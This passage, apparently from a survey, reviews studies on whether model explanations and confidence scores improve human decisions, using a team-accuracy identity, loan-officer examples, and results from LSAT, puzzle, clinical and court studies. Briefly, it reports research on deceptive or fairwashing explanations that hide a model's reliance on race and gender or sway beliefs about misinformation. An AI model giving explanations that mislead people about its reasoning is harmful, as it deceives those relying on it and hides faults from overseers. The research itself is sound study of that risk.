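The explanations led the officer to accept four more right outputs and six more wrong ones, so she now makes two more mistakes overall. But she also follows the model more often and would probably report more trust in it, so the explanations would look like a success in a study that measured only trust or reliance.

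### How reliance affects accuracy

Let p be the model's accuracy. Agreement is the share of the model's right outputs that people accept, and error recovery is the share of its wrong outputs that people reject in favour of the right answer. Then

team accuracy = p × agreement + (1 − p) × error recovery

This is true by definition, because a person can be right only by accepting a correct output or by rejecting a wrong one and finding the right answer without the model. Rejecting a wrong output is enough when there are only two possible answers, but when there are more, the person can still choose another wrong answer.

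Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Persuasion Paradox*, measured both rates on questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. They chose questions so that the language model's answers were right 60% of the time. For people who saw each answer with the model's written explanation, the result was

0.6 × 0.892 + 0.4 × 0.475 = 0.725

and for people who saw only the answer, it was

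0.6 × 0.625 + 0.4 × 0.275 = 0.485

Explanations raised both rates here. In the loan officer example, they raised agreement by some amount a and lowered recovery by some amount b. If the model's accuracy is p, such a change makes decisions more accurate only if p × a is greater than (1 − p) × b. The loss in recovery must therefore be less than 1.5 times the gain in agreement when the model is 60% accurate, and less than nine times the gain when it is 90% accurate.

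The same identity shows when a team beats the model on its own:

error recovery > p / (1 − p) × (1 − agreement)

It is hard for people to improve on a very accurate model, with or without explanations. Someone who rejects 10% of a model's right outputs has to correct more than 15% of its errors to be more accurate than the model alone if the model is 60% accurate, and more than 90% if it is 90% accurate.

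### Highlighted words and heat maps

Many early studies reported that explanations improved people's decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that in these studies the model alone was more accurate than people working with it. For example, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with a model and its explanations, but the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. When a model is that much better than its users, anything that makes them accept more of its outputs will improve their accuracy.

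Bansal and colleagues therefore picked examples on which the model was about as accurate as people. Their comparison group saw the model's answer and its confidence, so the study tested whether explanations helped beyond that. In a pilot study, 150 online workers judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative. The model was a linear classifier, and the explanations highlighted the words whose learned weights most influenced its answer.

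The highlights did not significantly change the workers' overall accuracy. With them, workers did slightly better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong. These highlights came straight from the model's computation, so unfaithful explanations are unlikely to account for the result. Some workers were also confused because the highlights didn't seem to match the model's behaviour, which suggests that a faithful explanation can look implausible.

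Another version also highlighted the words that supported the opposite answer. This reduced overreliance, presumably because it reminded workers to consider the alternative, but they were less accurate overall than with the simpler highlights.

The main study had 1,626 participants and added book reviews and LSAT questions. In every condition, people working with the model did better than people or the model alone. But explanations gave no significant improvement over showing the model's confidence. They made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether or not it was right.

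Doctors have had similar difficulties with heat maps. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients from case descriptions that included chest x-rays. Some clinicians also saw heat maps derived from the model using Grad-CAM. Jabbour and colleagues deliberately biased some of the models, including one that predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over.

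| Model's output | Change from the clinicians' unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

The heat maps of the biased models highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, so an attentive reader could have noticed the fault. But the maps reduced the harm by only about 2 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study was a randomised survey, so it doesn't show how clinicians would behave with a real patient whom they could examine.

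A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues showed that people often decide no better with explanations based on features or rules than with the prediction alone, according to *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026). *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Explanations made no significant difference to this. They have helped in some experiments, such as one from 2024, cited by Marusich and colleagues, in which visitors to an art festival decided which mushrooms to pick.

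### Written explanations

A language model can justify its answers in fluent prose, which most readers prefer to a chart of feature contributions. In a 2025 study summarised by Marusich and colleagues, Martens and colleagues used a language model to turn a predictive model's SHAP values into short narratives. General users found the narratives more convincing than the values alone in 93% of cases. The narratives also greatly improved people's scores on an objective test of how well they understood the predictive model's reasoning, but did not affect whether people's own decisions agreed with that model's.

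Cohen and colleagues tried to separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the answer it comes with. They gave 27 students visual puzzles in which one panel of a 3 × 3 grid was missing. The students answered each puzzle first on their own, again after seeing a model's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a written rationale from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heat map for a convolutional network. To make the heat map, the researchers blacked out one small square of the picture at a time and recorded how much the network's score changed.

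| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| On their own | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the model's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the model's answer made students more accurate but did not change their confidence. Their confidence rose when they saw the explanation, with no gain in accuracy. Cohen and colleagues also checked whether explanations helped students notice errors. Where a student had first disagreed with a wrong output, the share of right answers was about 34% both before and after the explanation. With 27 students, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

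In a second study, 100 people, split into five groups of 20, solved ten puzzles each. A third study used ten LSAT questions and four groups of 20. The model's answers were right six times out of ten in both studies. One group in each study saw the model's probability for each possible answer instead of an explanation.

| Task | What people saw with the answer | Agreement | Error recovery | Accuracy |
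|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | model's written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles | probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT | nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT | model's written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT | explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT | probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, accuracy was 53.5% with the answer alone and 55.0% with a heat map, so neither kind of explanation added much. The seemingly large gap in error recovery between written explanations and probabilities comes from a small sample. Twenty people saw four wrong outputs each, which gave only 80 chances to recover, and the two rates correspond to 13 and 30 successes.

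Cohen and colleagues have described this gap in two ways. In one account, they state that explanations substantially suppress people's ability to recover from errors. In a more cautious one, they acknowledge that the differences in recovery were not statistically significant. The cautious account is better supported. The test cited for the stronger claim compares six groups, but only five took part. The sixth was apparently a hypothetical policy that reused answers from the probability group. They also report the same test statistic, 50.55, for both recovery and accuracy, and in the LSAT results they report 22.30 for both. At least one figure in each pair is probably a copying error.

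The puzzles also differed between groups. Cohen and colleagues chose ten for each condition, six that the condition's model solved and four that it got wrong, so some groups may have had harder puzzles than others.

Written explanations did much better on the LSAT, where they raised accuracy by 24 percentage points over the answer alone. Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems, but the LSAT explanations also came from a newer model, which was told to write a sentence or two on every possible answer. For the puzzles, the model was told only to justify the best answer. The probabilities were also less useful on the LSAT, because the model often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer.

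Marusich and colleagues ran a larger test with 320 people, who predicted from a short profile whether someone earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. Participants saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right roughly 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction, and the others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The researchers had expected persuasive explanations to lower participants' accuracy, but it did not differ significantly between the groups.

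People followed the model significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none. Because most outputs were right, accuracy would have risen if reliance on right and wrong outputs had increased equally. When 70% of outputs are right (p = 0.7), accuracy stays the same only if reliance on wrong outputs rises about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as much as reliance on right ones. This fits an exploratory analysis in which much of the increase in reliance came from wrong outputs. Explanations did not improve the calibration of people's confidence in their decisions.

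### Confidence scores

Bansal et al. and Cohen et al. both compared explanations with a simpler aid, the model's confidence in its answer. Confidence scores are statistically calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Calibrated scores should help people decide when to follow a model.

Better-calibrated scores do not reliably lead to better decisions. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews two user studies. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that people tended to do better when the scores were deliberately too high or too low, and Cao and colleagues found that scores helped whether or not they were calibrated. In Cohen and colleagues' puzzle study, the probabilities that did best were the raw outputs of the network's softmax function, which were not calibrated.

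Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez's explanation, which Nalisnick and colleagues adopt, is that a person often has information the model lacks. Suppose the lending model reports 80% confidence for a group of applicants and is right for 80% of them. The loan officer has interviewed them all, and the model is right for 95% of those who impressed her and 65% of the rest. The 80% score is correct on average, but given what the officer knows, it is wrong for every applicant. A more useful score would be calibrated separately within each of her two groups.

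### The cost of checking

The results so far may look like evidence that people are careless, but accepting an output without checking it can be a sensible choice. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, describe the choice with a simple model. A correct decision earns a reward γ, a wrong one costs a penalty β, and working out the answer independently takes effort worth λ. If the AI is right with probability P_AI and the person with probability P_H, the person does best by accepting the output whenever

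P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

Suppose the loan officer gains 10 points for a correct decision and loses 10 for a mistake, and a proper review takes 2 points of effort. The last term is then 2/20, or 0.1. If she is right 85% of the time on her own, she should accept any output with at least a 75% chance of being right. If an output has an 80% chance, reviewing it would raise her chance of a correct decision by 5 percentage points. That gains her 1 point on average, which is less than the 2 points of effort. The bank would prefer the review, since it doesn't bear the officer's effort.

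Holstein and colleagues used the model to design payments rather than explanations. In their experiment, 180 people identified objects in distorted images. Giving people a bonus for solving an image on their own reduced overreliance and improved accuracy when the bonus applied only to images on which the AI had low confidence. When it applied to every image, it led some people to put the bonus ahead of accuracy.

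Under the formula, an explanation could help by making the output easier to check. If it cut the officer's effort from 2 points to 0.4, her threshold would rise from 75% to 83%, so she would check the output that has an 80% chance of being right. An explanation that only makes the output look more likely to be right raises her estimate of P_AI, which gives her less reason to check.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) explains the mixed results in a similar way, arguing that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets people verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow this. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) tested the role of effort directly in five experiments, in which 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Checking a path already drawn through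 a large maze is much easier than finding one. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was difficult and the explanation was easy to check. People also relied less on wrong answers when they were paid more for being right.

This account fits much of the other evidence. A written explanation of an LSAT answer refers to steps in an argument, which the reader can compare with the text of the question. With a written account of a visual puzzle, the reader first has to translate the words back into shapes and positions. A reader can't use a story about a student's study habits to verify that the student will pass. A short beer review is quick to read in full, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that highlights may have led people to stop reading too early.

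Experienced users seem to use explanations they can check. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 skilled trivia players in a tournament with 16 AI systems. The players gave their own answer before seeing the AI's answers, confidence and explanations. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped players abandon wrong answers 12% more often. But the systems wrote their own explanations, so the explanations that cited clues may also have been better in other ways.

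The AI was more likely to be right when its reasoning was coherent and it understood the question well, but players put more trust in explanations that contained quotations or resembled the question on the surface. Unlike the people in most of these experiments, the players tended to rely on the AI too little rather than too much. They failed to adopt a right answer in 3.9% of the cases where the AI could have helped, and switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 1.7%. Overreliance is therefore not inevitable, at least among people who know the subject and have something to lose.

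The effort of checking can't be the only reason. In Cohen and colleagues' LSAT study, the expert and model explanations were both short texts about the same kind of argument, but people were right only 55.5% of the time when they read the experts' explanations, compared with 72.5% when they read the model's.

The account is especially discouraging for attributions. As Oh and Jin argued, even a faithful explanation describes only the model. A loan officer who wants to check the decision on applicant A needs evidence about whether A will repay, which A's gradient doesn't provide.

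Attributions can expose an error when the model relies on something the reader knows is irrelevant. For example, the explanation let developers see that their classifier was using the word "Posting" to detect atheism. Jabbour and colleagues' biased models gave clinicians a similar opportunity, but most of the loss in diagnostic accuracy remained even with explanations. A developer looking for faults has time to study many heat maps, while a doctor sees one map for one patient and has to suspect the model before the map is of any use.

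### Misleading explanations

An explanation that raises trust regardless of merit can help someone hide a model's faults. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) tested this with a model that used race and gender to recommend which defendants should get bail. The study used explanations that matched most of the model's decisions but mentioned neither attribute, a form of fairwashing. People with legal training were far more willing to trust the model after reading these than after reading an explanation that named race and gender. They knew what would make a bail model unacceptable but could check for it only in the explanation they were given.

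In a 2025 study cited by Marusich and colleagues, Danry and colleagues had language models explain whether a piece of news was true. Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. The explanations that Marusich and colleagues tested, however persuasive, always supported the model's actual prediction, so their finding of no change in accuracy doesn't extend to deliberate deception.

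A wrong explanation can do harm even when the answer is right. In *Don't be fooled* (2025), Spitzer and colleagues gave 160 people correct advice with incorrect explanations. The participants picked up the faulty reasoning and did worse when they later did the task without the AI. The accuracy identity doesn't include this harm because it counts only decisions made with the model.

### Explanations for people affected by a decision

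A loan officer can overrule the model, but an applicant or a defendant can only accept the decision or contest it. The UCD Smurfit School press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes a study in which 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some were told how the AI worked, some how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. All ratings in the next table are on a seven-point scale.

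| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI works) or 4.33 (how it reached the result) |

The researchers attribute the rise in trust to a sense that the procedure was fair, and above all to feeling respected. The press release presents the results as good news for courts but doesn't report whether the rulings were right. A person who doesn't appeal a wrong ruling because the explanation reassured them loses the chance to correct it. A study of calibration would need to include both right and wrong rulings and test whether explanations discouraged appeals only against the right ones.

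*Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, reports two experiments in which people saw AI judges as less fair than human ones. Making the AI's decisions more interpretable narrowed this gap, as did giving people a hearing before the AI judge. These findings are also about perception. Perceived fairness matters because people are more likely to obey the law when they see courts as fair, but a court can seem fair and still decide badly.

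### What researchers have tested on people

None of the experiments described here varied the robustness of an explanation while keeping the model and its outputs the same. An experiment could do so with pairs of applicants like A and B, whose gradients are opposite but whose SmoothGrad explanations are almost the same. The experimenter could show many such pairs to two groups of loan officers, giving one group gradients and the other SmoothGrad explanations, and compare the groups' agreement and error recovery.

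It isn't clear which group would do better. Officers who saw opposite reasons for nearly identical applicants might stop trusting a model that was right about both. They might also look more closely at applicants near the border between the two regions, where the reasons actually change. Steady explanations could raise trust in right and wrong outputs alike, as fluent text has done.

Studies that test explanations on people are rare across explainability research. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainability in a large research database. Only 253 had titles or abstracts with terms that suggested an evaluation with people. The team read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested an explanation on anyone.

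The true share is probably higher. The search included phrases such as "user test", "human evaluation" and "user interview", but omitted "user study", a very common term for this kind of experiment. Moshkovitz and colleagues estimated the share at leading machine-learning conferences at 11%, and Suh and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 300 papers in which one in five had tested explanations with users. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their search may be far off, but note that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%.

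Many of the 128 studies would be weak evidence about reliance in any case. Suh and colleagues report that many only asked people whether they found the output explainable, or which of two explanations was better when one was plainly bad. Many also used college students in place of the pilots, doctors or security experts the method was meant for, and 13 did not report how many people took part.
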